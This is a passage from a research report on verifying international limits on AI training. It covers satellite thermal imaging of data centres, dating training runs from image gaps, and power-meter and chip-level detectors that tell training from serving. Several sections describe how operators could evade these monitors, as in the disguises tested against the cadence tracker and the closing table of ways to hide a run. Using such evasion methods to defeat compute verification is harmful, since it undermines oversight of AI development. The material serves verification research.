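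In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of this kind, showing a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear as distinct warm features, and the company says the image shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu did not name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine at Rockdale, thought to be the largest in the country.

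SatVu described the activity in the image as "near-real-time", but the image was about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* attributes it to HotSat-1, which worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The image is no less informative about the mine, but its age means that SatVu had not used it to report activity as it happened.

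The image is good evidence that a satellite can pick out warm equipment at a very large computing site, but weaker evidence about AI data centres. Many Bitcoin mines blow outdoor air straight through simple sheds, so their heat may be easier to detect than heat from an insulated hall. If the site is Riot's, it can also draw seven times as much power as a 100 MW training run.

SatVu's announcement gives no temperatures and no figure for the mine's power use at the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such images with a data centre's metered load. Without one, it is reasonable to infer that a warm chiller was running, but there is no way to tell whether the hall behind it was at 40% or 90% of capacity. A bitcoin mine would be a good place to make the comparison, because some mines in Texas shut down for hours when electricity is expensive. A satellite could photograph the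 same equipment on and off within a day or two, and researchers could compare the images with the meter readings if the owner released them.

SatVu makes larger claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), telling investors that heat from chillers and substations shifts with workload and can reveal, days or weeks before any announcement, that a data centre has started up. Both claims are plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support them. It also advertises oversight "regardless of weather", which thermal infrared cannot provide because cloud blocks it.

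Heat at the chillers would not prove that a data centre had started computing. Before the servers arrive, contractors commonly test the cooling and power systems with load banks, electric heaters that stand in for computers. A full-scale test can draw as much power as the finished hall and send its heat through the same chillers. Yongbyon presented the same problem, because a temporary heater might have warmed the light-water reactor's discharge, but at data centres such tests are routine.

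SatVu's best examples so far come from the oil industry. *First light real insight* presents early HotSat-2 images, including one of a refinery in Cuba taken before anyone had publicly acknowledged its restart. A verifier would want to do something similar with data centres, but a refinery is a much easier target because its furnaces and flares run at hundreds of degrees, while a chiller may be only 10 or 20 °C warmer than the air.

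HotSat cameras also use shorter wavelengths than Landsat's. They work in the mid-wave infrared (eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*), roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. A shorter wavelength gives finer detail from a telescope of the same size and makes the temperature reading less sensitive to emissivity. Near 4 micrometres, a surface at everyday temperatures gives off about 4% more radiation for each extra degree, so a 1% error in emissivity shifts the result by only a quarter of a degree.

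The disadvantage is sunlight, which is still fairly strong at these wavelengths. A surface at 27 °C that reflects 30% of it can send up about as much reflected sunlight as radiation it emits itself. Shiny metal casings and ducts could therefore look hot by day even if the equipment inside were off. This is a strong reason to prefer night images, which HotSat-2 can also take. The satellite entered commercial operation in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In December, SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from its successor, HotSat-3.

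### Dry and evaporative cooling

Sites with dry cooling should give the clearest thermal signal. An air-cooled chiller or dry cooler passes all its heat to the air through metal fins, so the fins must be warmer than the air in every season. On a clear night they would also stand out against a roof that had cooled below the air temperature. A good image could then distinguish working units from idle ones, unless the fans hid the warm parts.

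The temperature of the cooling units is still a poor measure of load. As with the discharge pipe at Yongbyon, the heat depends on the flow as well as the temperature rise. The 100 MW site described above warms its air by 10 °C. If its load fell to 50 MW, the controls could halve the airflow, and the air would still leave 10 °C warmer. The thermal image would look much the same because it shows temperature but not airflow. Some operators turn off whole units when the load falls, so counting the warm ones would give a rough estimate of the load. Others keep every unit on and slow the fans, which takes much less electricity to move the same amount of air, so the count would not change.

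Transformers may be a better guide. The heat from resistance in a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so at half load it is a quarter of what it is at full load. But a transformer stays somewhat warm whenever it is connected, because magnetising its core takes power even if the servers are off. Its oil also takes hours to warm up or cool down. Operators often install spare transformers and share the load among all of them, and in China the substation may be indoors. To estimate the load from the temperature, an analyst would need at least one image taken when the load was known.

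Evaporative cooling is harder to interpret because a working tower can look cold. On a dry 40 °C afternoon, a tower might cool its water to about 25 °C and blow out damp air at about 30 °C. Its wet surfaces would be cooler than the surrounding air and far cooler than sunlit paving. An idle tower would dry out and warm up, so an analyst looking for hot spots could mistake it for a working one.

In cold weather, an evaporative cooling tower is much easier to spot because of its plume. If evaporation carries away 80% of a 100 MW heat load, the towers release about 33 kilograms of water vapour a second. A thick plume of droplets, unlike warm, dry air, is opaque in the thermal infrared, so it can show up in both optical and thermal images. Dry cooling produces no plume, so an analyst would have to rely on the warmth of the equipment alone.

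Evaporation seems to remove only a small part of data centres' heat, even in northern Virginia, where they are most concentrated. The German broadcaster DW reports that almost 300 data centres there used nearly 2 billion gallons of water in 2023. If all of it had evaporated, it would have carried away about 580 MW on average, or less than 2 MW per site. Large data centres draw many times that, so most of their heat must have left by dry cooling. Public anger about water use may push operators to use more dry cooling, in which case satellites would see fewer plumes and more warm metal.

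Some cooling systems run dry for most of the year and use water only on hot days, when outdoor air alone cannot cool the equipment enough. At such a site, the coolers could look colder on the first hot afternoon of summer than they did the day before, even though the computers were drawing the same amount of power.

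## From a series of images to the dates of a run

A sharper thermal camera may eventually show reliably whether a data centre's cooling equipment is working. But even if it never confused an idle site with a running one, it could only place the start of a run between the last image that shows the site idle and the first that shows it running. The precision of its dates would therefore depend on how often it gets a clear view.

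### Gaps between usable images

Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a site every eight days. If half the passes give a usable image, usable images come 16 days apart on average. But the gap that contains the start of a run averages 24 days, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps alternated between 8 and 24 days, for example, three-quarters of dates would fall in the 24-day gaps.

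Let D be the time between passes and p the chance that a pass gives a usable image, independently of the other passes. Then

average time between usable images = D / p

average gap around a random start date = D × (2 − p) / p.

With D = 8 days and p = 0.5, these come to 16 and 24 days. An analyst who guessed that the run started in the middle of the gap would be off by six days on average. Nearly one start in five would fall in a gap of 40 days or more. The end date is equally uncertain. For a 90-day run, an analyst could on average narrow the length to between 66 and 114 days.

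Short pauses are easy to miss. A five-day pause has a five-in-eight chance of coinciding with a pass, and half the passes are unusable, so the chance of seeing the pause is about 31%. More satellites would improve all of these figures:

| Time between passes | Average time between usable images | Average gap around a start date | Chance of seeing a five-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 16 days | 24 days | 31% |
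| 4 days | 8 days | 12 days | 56% |
| 2 days | 4 days | 6 days | 81% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 97% |

The table assumes that cloud comes and goes at random between passes, but one cloudy spell can spoil several passes in a row. This matters more as the passes get closer together. SatVu expects to have a constellation of ten satellites by the end of 2029, which could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026). If half of all days were completely overcast, analysts could date a run that started on a clear day to within about an hour. A run that started on an overcast day would fall in a cloudy spell lasting three days on average, however many satellites passed overhead. Each SatVu image also covers only 16 square kilometres, so a verifier watching hundreds of sites would not get 20 images a day of every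 one.

The assumption that half of all passes are usable may be optimistic. At Portsmouth, Bernstein found about five suitable images a year, while a single Landsat satellite can take at most about 22 by day. Some archived images had no preview, so the true number may have been higher. If only five in 22 passes were usable, the average gap around a start date would be about 125 days with one satellite and 62 days with two. Night images could double the number of opportunities.

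Real sensors also make mistakes. At Yongbyon, Landsat missed a running reactor in half of the months that could be checked. A perfect sensor on Landsat's schedule would first detect a run an average of 12 days after it began, but one that missed a running site on half of its passes would take 28 days. Analysts also couldn't treat the imperfect sensor's last "idle" reading as the earliest possible start, because the site might already have been running that day.

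A single positive reading shows only that a site was running by a certain date. SatVu reports that HotSat-2 photographed the Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. That image could not show when the refinery had started.

### From power and time to FLOP

Once analysts have dates, they can combine them with a site's power to estimate how much computing it could have done. Epoch AI converts power into chips by allowing for the other equipment in the servers and the network:

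number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74).

For 700-watt H100s, 100 MW of IT power supports about 82,000 chips.

Epoch AI puts an H100's peak rate at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs use. Chips don't sustain that rate in training because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 35% of it for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

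82,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

With 16-bit numbers, an H100 does about half as many operations a second, so the same chips would do about 2 × 10^26 in the same time. The site could look the same from outside in either case.

Newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch AI estimates that Google Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 84,000 per 100 MW. For a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* gives 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW, or 97,000 per 100 MW. Both ratios are close to the figure for H100s. But Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or 229,000 per 100 MW. An analyst who still assumed H100s would underestimate the site's computing capacity almost threefold.

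For a run of several months, dating errors add no more uncertainty to the compute estimate than other errors do. If the images show only that a 90-day run lasted between 66 and 114 days, the estimate of its total compute ranges from 3.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the dates are exact but the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range is 3.2 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

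### Limits that a large site reaches in hours

Some proposed agreements set limits far below this total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft, a run's total would be the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operator could not reduce the total by using 8-bit numbers.

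The site with 100 MW of IT power would reach these limits very quickly:

| Total | Significance | Time needed | Chance of a usable Landsat image during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval required above this | 3 minutes | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Limit on further training of existing models | 29 minutes | About 1 in 800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training runs above this | 5 hours | About 1 in 80 |
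| 10^26 FLOP | Size of a recent frontier run | 20 days | 82% |

Scher and colleagues calculate similar times. They estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. That corresponds to running the chips at their full 16-bit rate.

A smaller site would take longer to complete a run, but a site slow enough for images to date the run would be too small to find. With 10 MW of IT power, a run would reach 10^24 FLOP in two days. For the run to last 24 days, the average gap between images around a start date, the operator could use only about 700 chips. Those chips would need less than 1 MW, and a data centre that small can look like an ordinary commercial building.

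Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the facility and approve a run in writing before it could begin, so the treaty does not depend on images for timing. Scher and colleagues consider satellites very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which is a different task from dating the clusters' activity.

Satellites would be better at dating runs if the compute limit were much higher. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need about 200 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, enough time for Landsat to take about a dozen usable images. But the largest sites are already much faster. With the 1.11 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2, a run could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 hours and 10^27 in about 15 days.

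Developers have also been making their largest runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training times. It expected frontier runs to reach the nine-month economic limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. A nine-month run would give about 17 usable Landsat images. The very largest runs may therefore stay long enough to date, but a run of any fixed size becomes harder to date as sites get faster, including a run at a treaty limit unless the parties keep revising that limit.

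### Why a few images a year were enough for nuclear plants

Bernstein could accept a few clear images a year because a diffusion plant changes slowly. Its stages hold a large amount of uranium, and the plant takes a long time to reach a new equilibrium after any change. Five images a year are 73 days apart on average, so a change that takes months will usually be visible in at least one image while it is under way.

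Shorter changes require more frequent images, even at nuclear sites. Analysts could date the steady flow of water at Yongbyon's light-water reactor to within three days only because they had images from every few days. CSIS, which used one Landsat image a month, considered the method suitable for sustained operations and for equipment that warms and cools slowly, such as heating plants. When a source reported an interruption in the middle of a month, CSIS found it hard to tell whether an image from the 13th was taken during it.

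A training run has very little of this inertia. The software regularly saves the model's state in a file called a checkpoint, so an operator can stop the run within minutes and resume it later from the last checkpoint. Power can change even faster. Mughees and colleagues describe how a site's power can fall within seconds from near its maximum towards an idle level of 20–25% while chips exchange results or save a checkpoint, then recover just as quickly. The cooling system would smooth out such brief dips but would respond to a day-long pause.

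Missing a five-day pause changes the estimated size of a 90-day run by only about 6%. But a pause can also separate two runs, so if all the usable images show a busy site, the operator could have done one long run or several shorter ones.

The cost of a data centre makes training runs harder to date, because it gives the owner a strong reason to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion, or about $2 million a day over five years. When one run ends, the owner will therefore want to give the chips other work straight away. If they do, the site keeps producing heat, and a thermal image doesn't show that the run has ended.

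### Changes that are not starts or stops

Weather can produce false dates as well as gaps. If a run begins during a cloudy season, the first positive reading will come when the sky clears, so apparent start dates tend to bunch at the beginning of the clear season. A windy day followed by a calm one can also make equipment look newly switched on.

Seasonal changes in cooling are harder to correct for because they happen at the site itself. Suppose a site's computers draw a steady 100 MW and its PUE rises from 1.1 in winter to 1.3 in summer. The power for cooling and other overheads would triple from 10 to 30 MW without any change in the computing. More fans or chillers would be running in July than in January, and an analyst might mistake that for the start of a run.

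Sites with two kinds of cooling can also mislead an analyst who watches only one of them. The Federation of American Scientists identified both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at the first Colossus. If an operator shifted heat from the towers to the chillers, the chillers would warm up and the towers' plumes would shrink. This would look like the start of a run to an analyst watching only the chillers, and like the end of one to an analyst watching only the towers.

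Rescaling the temperatures in each image, as CSIS did at Yongbyon, can correct for changes that affect the whole scene, such as warmer air, but not for a cooling system that works differently in summer. It would be better to compare the site with itself in the same month a year earlier, or with a similar data centre nearby where analysts already know the load. But a new site has no earlier year to compare, and a closed country may have no data centre with a known load.

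User demand can create patterns too. Mughees and colleagues describe surges around particular events, in addition to the daily and weekly cycles of serving. A popular product launch could keep a site's power use high for weeks, much as a training run would.

Landsat's schedule could make an ordinary weekly cycle look like a series of training runs. One of its two satellites passes over a site every eight days, so each pass falls one day later in the week than the last, and seven passes cover every day of the week. If the site were quieter at weekends and the sensor could detect the difference, the record would show five busier readings and then two quieter ones, repeating every 56 days. Each apparent run would last about 40 days. More frequent passes would reveal the weekly cycle.

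### Dating a site's first operation

Analysts have a much better chance of working out when a new data centre began to operate. Installing and testing the equipment takes months, so a gap of 24 days between usable images matters less. Construction images give an earliest date, as at Ajman, and the first reliable sign of heat from the computers would give a latest one.

Published start dates can be badly wrong. The data company SynMax (2026) examined the Vineland data centre in New Jersey, where a 50 MW hall was listed as operational from October 2025. A drone flown over the site on 9 March 2026 detected no heat to suggest that the hall was running, though the building looked complete. A second hall, listed as operational from February, was still in the early stages of construction. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in finding such errors, but a hall still under construction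 is strong evidence that the listed date was wrong.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows how hard it can be for a verifier to choose a single start date. SynMax (2026) used satellite images to date the completion of two halls to mid-January 2026. Microsoft brought equipment online in April and announced on 23 June that the facility was fully operational. Yet when SynMax later flew a thermal drone over one hall, only some sections of the cooling equipment were warm, which SynMax interpreted as a partial or rising load. Heat in April could have come from testing, and heat in the summer from a hall that was only partly in use.

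The most detailed published attempt to follow a data centre's start-up from space measured pollution instead of heat. The data centre, Colossus 2, draws power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) tracks the NOx from the plant's turbines using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States hourly. A single observation is too noisy to show the plume reliably, so the team rotated the cloud-free observations to align their wind directions, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the background from before the turbines arrived.

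A plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues had tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, where it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average, and they corrected the estimate for this bias. The plume is good evidence that the gas plant was running by December. The plant may have started earlier at a level too low to detect, and the measurement does not show what the computers were doing.

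Emissions at Southaven also lagged behind the installed turbine capacity, which suggests that the operator used only part of the fleet at first. An analyst who counted turbines in optical images would therefore have dated full operation too early. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the level expected under a permit for 41 cleaner turbines. TEMPO could not have detected emissions at the permitted level with this method. If the cleaner turbines replace the temporary ones, the plume should disappear from the data while the site keeps running, which could look like a shutdown.

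A date for first operation is useful because it limits what a site can have finished. If a site with 100 MW of IT power and H100-class chips began operating on 1 March, it could not have completed a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP on its own before about the end of May. Analysts can work out this limit without identifying the run itself, though the exact date depends on their estimates of capacity, chip type and efficiency.

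### Dating one run at a busy site

After a site fills up, a new run may hardly change its power use. A 300 MW site that averages 70% of capacity draws 210 MW. If the operator switches a third of the site from serving at 70% of capacity to training at 95%, the total rises by only 25 MW, or 12%, although the run occupies 100 MW of capacity. A change in the weather or a surge in user demand could easily change the load by as much, and no one has yet shown that satellites can measure a data centre's load that precisely.

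More frequent images would not show when a run started if the site was equally busy before and after. Evidence of the start would have to come from how the chips' power use varies from second to second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a power meter could usually detect undisguised training within five minutes.

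## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

### A rhythm of about one cycle a second

The thousands of chips in a large training run have to stay synchronized. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of the data at high power. The chips then exchange results, which draws less power, so that they all begin the next iteration with the same updated model. The rhythm of this rise and fall in power is the run's iteration cadence. At one iteration a second, a 90-day run repeats the cycle almost eight million times.

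*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern from published studies, because no measurements from the newest data centres were public. In the model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise. A run that draws 100 MW while computing would therefore drop to about 70 MW and recover roughly once a second.

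Power draw swings more slowly in some training runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured swings ranging from one a second to one every few tens of seconds. The swings can be strong enough to detect from outside the site. The American utility Dominion found a swing that repeated about 0.4 times a second in a year of grid measurements and at first mistook it for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

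Serving has no such shared rhythm because the work changes at every step, as the software adds new requests and removes finished ones. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that shift rapidly between reading a prompt (high power), writing the answer (lower power) and standing idle. The fluctuations of servers that work independently also partly cancel out, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of their number, while the swing of synchronised chips grows in direct proportion to theirs.

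Over hours and days, training draws steadier power than serving models to users, because user demand rises and falls. A verifier could look for this flat daily profile or for rapid, regular swings in power draw.

### Following a cadence that wanders

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect the fast rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a facility using Ko and Zhu's model of training. One dominant job took 90% of the computing load's peak power. Four smaller training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models using less data, shared the rest. They simulated 400 five-minute recordings, half with training as the dominant job and half with serving.

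The cadence of a real run drifts, which makes the run harder to detect. An iteration can't finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs when the cadence was steady, but only 59% when it drifted by 0.1 cycles a second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4.

The team therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts each recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

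V = [Σ L(j, k_j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|] / n

Here k_j is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j, and n is the number of frames. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency relative to the frame's median, so it measures how far the swing stands out. The penalty λ, set to 1, lowers the score when the path jumps between frequencies. A real cadence scores high because it stays strong along a path whose frequency changes slowly. In noise from serving, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, so any path that follows it incurs a large penalty.

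The team set the threshold so that 1% of the serving recordings would exceed it. The tracker then detected every training run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles a second. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast swings before sampling them would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

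Even a 1% error rate for each five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. For longer periods, the team combined the evidence from all the windows and allowed a false alarm at about one honest site in a thousand. It then simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Nearly all the others would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued.

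In small-scale training, the two most effective disguises also needed 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result. With 93% more computing, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips. But the team measured these increases on a model with 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3 405B, and leaves open whether they would apply to the largest models.

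### Synthetic data and look-alike loads

The false-alarm rate depends mostly on the simulation of serving, which is also the part with the weakest support. Ko and Zhu had not modelled serving, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own simulation, which they deliberately made noisy but did not check against measurements. A real site might have regular rhythms that the simulation lacks, which would cause more false alarms.

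The team simulated five regular loads that were not training runs, including an oscillating power controller and user requests that arrived in pulses. Classifiers that used much more of the recording than the tracker did still labelled at least 97% of these loads as training. A meter detects a regular schedule of power use, which work other than training can also follow.

At least one such rhythm exists in real hardware. On a single Nvidia A100, the chip's power management produced an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied. Dominion's 0.4 falls within that range, so frequency alone does not identify the cause. Training is still the more likely explanation, because the oscillations from thousands of separate chips would mostly cancel out. A verifier could list each facility's known rhythms, but would need access to the site to do so.

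Even if power draw showed for certain that a training run was taking place, it would not show the run's size. The energy each operation uses depends on the number format and the data, and a power meter can't identify either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record could not rule out. In the worst case, that amount was 116% of the most computing the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.

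Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observation, cut the figure to 5.9% at best. If that percentage held for the 82,000-H100 site described earlier, its operator could hide about 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is roughly 40 times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

### Measuring closer to the chip

The cadence almost disappears on a single chip, because the chip doesn't have to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of an A100 by only a few watts, out of about 370. Researchers who monitor individual chips therefore look for other traces of training.

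Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, serving and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, a step that changes the model's parameters and does not happen during serving. Chips spend much of this step moving data in and out of memory, so their power briefly dips.

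In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled the readings once a second. That would be too slow for a meter at the site's entrance, but it was enough for their classifier, which could combine all nine readings and did not have to find a one-second rhythm in a single signal. However, the operator controls the software that the readings pass through, so the method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering.

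In November, Kimpson (2026) tried the reverse approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The detector learned only what the declared work looked like, in this case serving and idling on one H200, and flagged anything different. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

| Study | Source of the readings | Readings a second | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
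|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for the whole site | 2 or more | Simulated site | At least 96% of runs caught in five minutes | 87% of runs caught in a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | 1 | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a chip's power cables | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
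| Kimpson | Probe on a chip's power cables | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught | At least 99.9% |

The last row looks best, but the result depends on a clean recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the detector raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapted the disguise to evade the detector.

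### Why the cadence does not reach a satellite

These methods all need an instrument on the chips or on the site's power supply. A satellite measures heat from the same electricity, but the cooling system smooths out the rhythm before the heat reaches the open air. A site's electricity demand can change within roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* But the heat first warms the metal plates on the chips, then the coolant, then the outdoor equipment, each of which stores heat and averages out fast changes.

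If the whole chain behaves like a single store of heat, it weakens a repeating swing by a factor of

√(1 + (2π × f × τ)²),

where f is the number of swings a second. The time constant τ is the time the system takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. With a time constant of ten minutes, or 600 seconds, the cooling loop weakens a one-second swing about 3,770 times.

The dry-cooled 100 MW site described earlier warms its air by 10 °C. If its load fell by 30 MW and stayed there, and the fans kept the same speed, the exhaust would cool by 3 °C. The same 30 MW swing has much less effect when it repeats quickly:

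| Time for one full swing | Factor by which the loop weakens it | Temperature change left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,770 | 0.0008 °C |
| 10 seconds | 377 | 0.008 °C |
| 10 minutes | 6.4 | 0.5 °C |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 2.1 °C |
| 1 day | 1.001 | 3 °C |

The one-second swing in power changes the temperature by only about a hundredth of the disagreement between the two Landsat satellites. This assumes a time constant of ten minutes, which corresponds to about 1,400 tonnes of water in a cooling loop that warms by 10 °C. With a tenth as much water, the time constant would be one minute, but the change would still be less than 0.01 °C.

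Satellites also take images too infrequently. The tracker needs two readings a second for several minutes, but SatVu's planned constellation, even at its maximum of 20 passes a day, would provide one image every 72 minutes on average. A satellite that filmed the site as it passed over could take readings fast enough, but the temperature of the equipment it filmed would hardly change.

### Would a flat daily load give training away?

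A daily cycle in a data center's power draw shows up almost unchanged in the heat its cooling system gives off. If the power used for serving models rises and falls with user demand and the power used for training does not, then a site that gives off as much heat at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon might be training a model.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, provide a way to test this. They measured the power of H100 servers during training, fine-tuning and serving, then simulated a year at two sites. A 1 MW site only served users. A 10 MW site ran a mixture of training and fine-tuning jobs. Dividing the standard deviation of each site's power by its average shows how much the load varied:

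| Average share of servers in use | Variation at the serving site | Variation at the training site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 36% |
| 40% | 28% | 45% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% |

The training site's load was less steady than the other site's in every case. It depended on when people submitted jobs, which they did more often after eight in the morning. An analyst who took a flat load as the sign of training would have chosen the wrong site. But the training site's load came from many short jobs, modelled on measured ones that used at most 64 chips and finished within hours. A single run that filled a site for months would be much steadier. The figures include weekly and seasonal changes as well as daily ones.

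A serving site's power draw can also look flat. At 80% average use, the serving site's daily rhythm faded because all its servers were busy for much of the day. Serving users on several continents would also weaken the rhythm, and an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work.

Many sites will handle both training and serving. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips that the company can use for either. If a 100 MW site used half its power for a steady training run and half for serving, a 40% fall in the serving load at night would reduce the site's total by 20%. A site that only served users spread across time zones could show the same dip.

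Landsat would be poorly timed to measure that dip. It passes at around ten in the morning, and its night passes come about twelve hours later. At the simulated serving site, requests rose after nine in the morning and began to fall after ten at night, so both passes would come during or close to the busy period and miss the quiet hours before dawn.

Even with satellite passes at other hours, analysts would have to separate a 20% change in load from the effect of colder night air on the outdoor equipment, and slower fans could hide the change completely.

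### Training that consists mostly of generating text

Reinforcement learning makes the difference in power draw between training and serving much smaller. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers to a set of problems, and software scores them and adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers takes the same kind of computing as serving.

Generating answers also takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured it at 49% of each training step for ordinary answers and 58% for longer ones. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) or more.

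*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured power draw during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The chips that generated answers drew about 600 watts each. Those that updated the model drew 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. For the larger reasoning model, generating answers took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training. Morrison and colleagues call this work "functionally identical" to large-scale serving.

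Reinforcement learning is a problem for detectors that depend on the cadence or the optimiser update. A chip that only writes answers never performs an update, so a probe on its power cable could correctly indicate serving while the chip was taking part in a training run. A meter for the whole site might pick up a slower rhythm as the system alternated between writing and updating. But the Olmo 3 reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so each cycle probably took minutes, well outside the range that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues recorded any reinforcement learning jobs.

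The daily profile is less affected, because reinforcement learning can continue all night without users. But a flat profile would show only that the work did not depend on people being awake. Experiments and the bulk production of training text can also run around the clock. Excluding the production of training text, development work such as experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip time spent on Olmo 3, and the final training runs took 18%. If other developers divide their computing similarly, a steady load at an AI laboratory's data centre is more likely to come from experiments than from final training.

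## How operators can hide a run by shifting or filling loads

The difficulties so far would arise even at a site whose operator had nothing to hide. An operator who wanted to conceal a run could add to them. Bernstein listed six ways to disguise a change in operations at a diffusion plant. He did not test or cost them, but most have a counterpart at a data centre:

| At a diffusion plant | At a data centre |
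|---|---|
| Feed enriched uranium back to the start of the cascade ("batch recycle") | Switch the same chips from serving to training |
| Add unrelated heat sources in or near the building | Run other work on idle chips, or build next to a power plant |
| Choose where the cooling towers stand | Put the cooling equipment some distance from the hall |
| Change the roof's emissivity | Coat the outdoor cooling equipment |
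| Change the building's cooling or insulation | Little to gain, because modern halls are already insulated |
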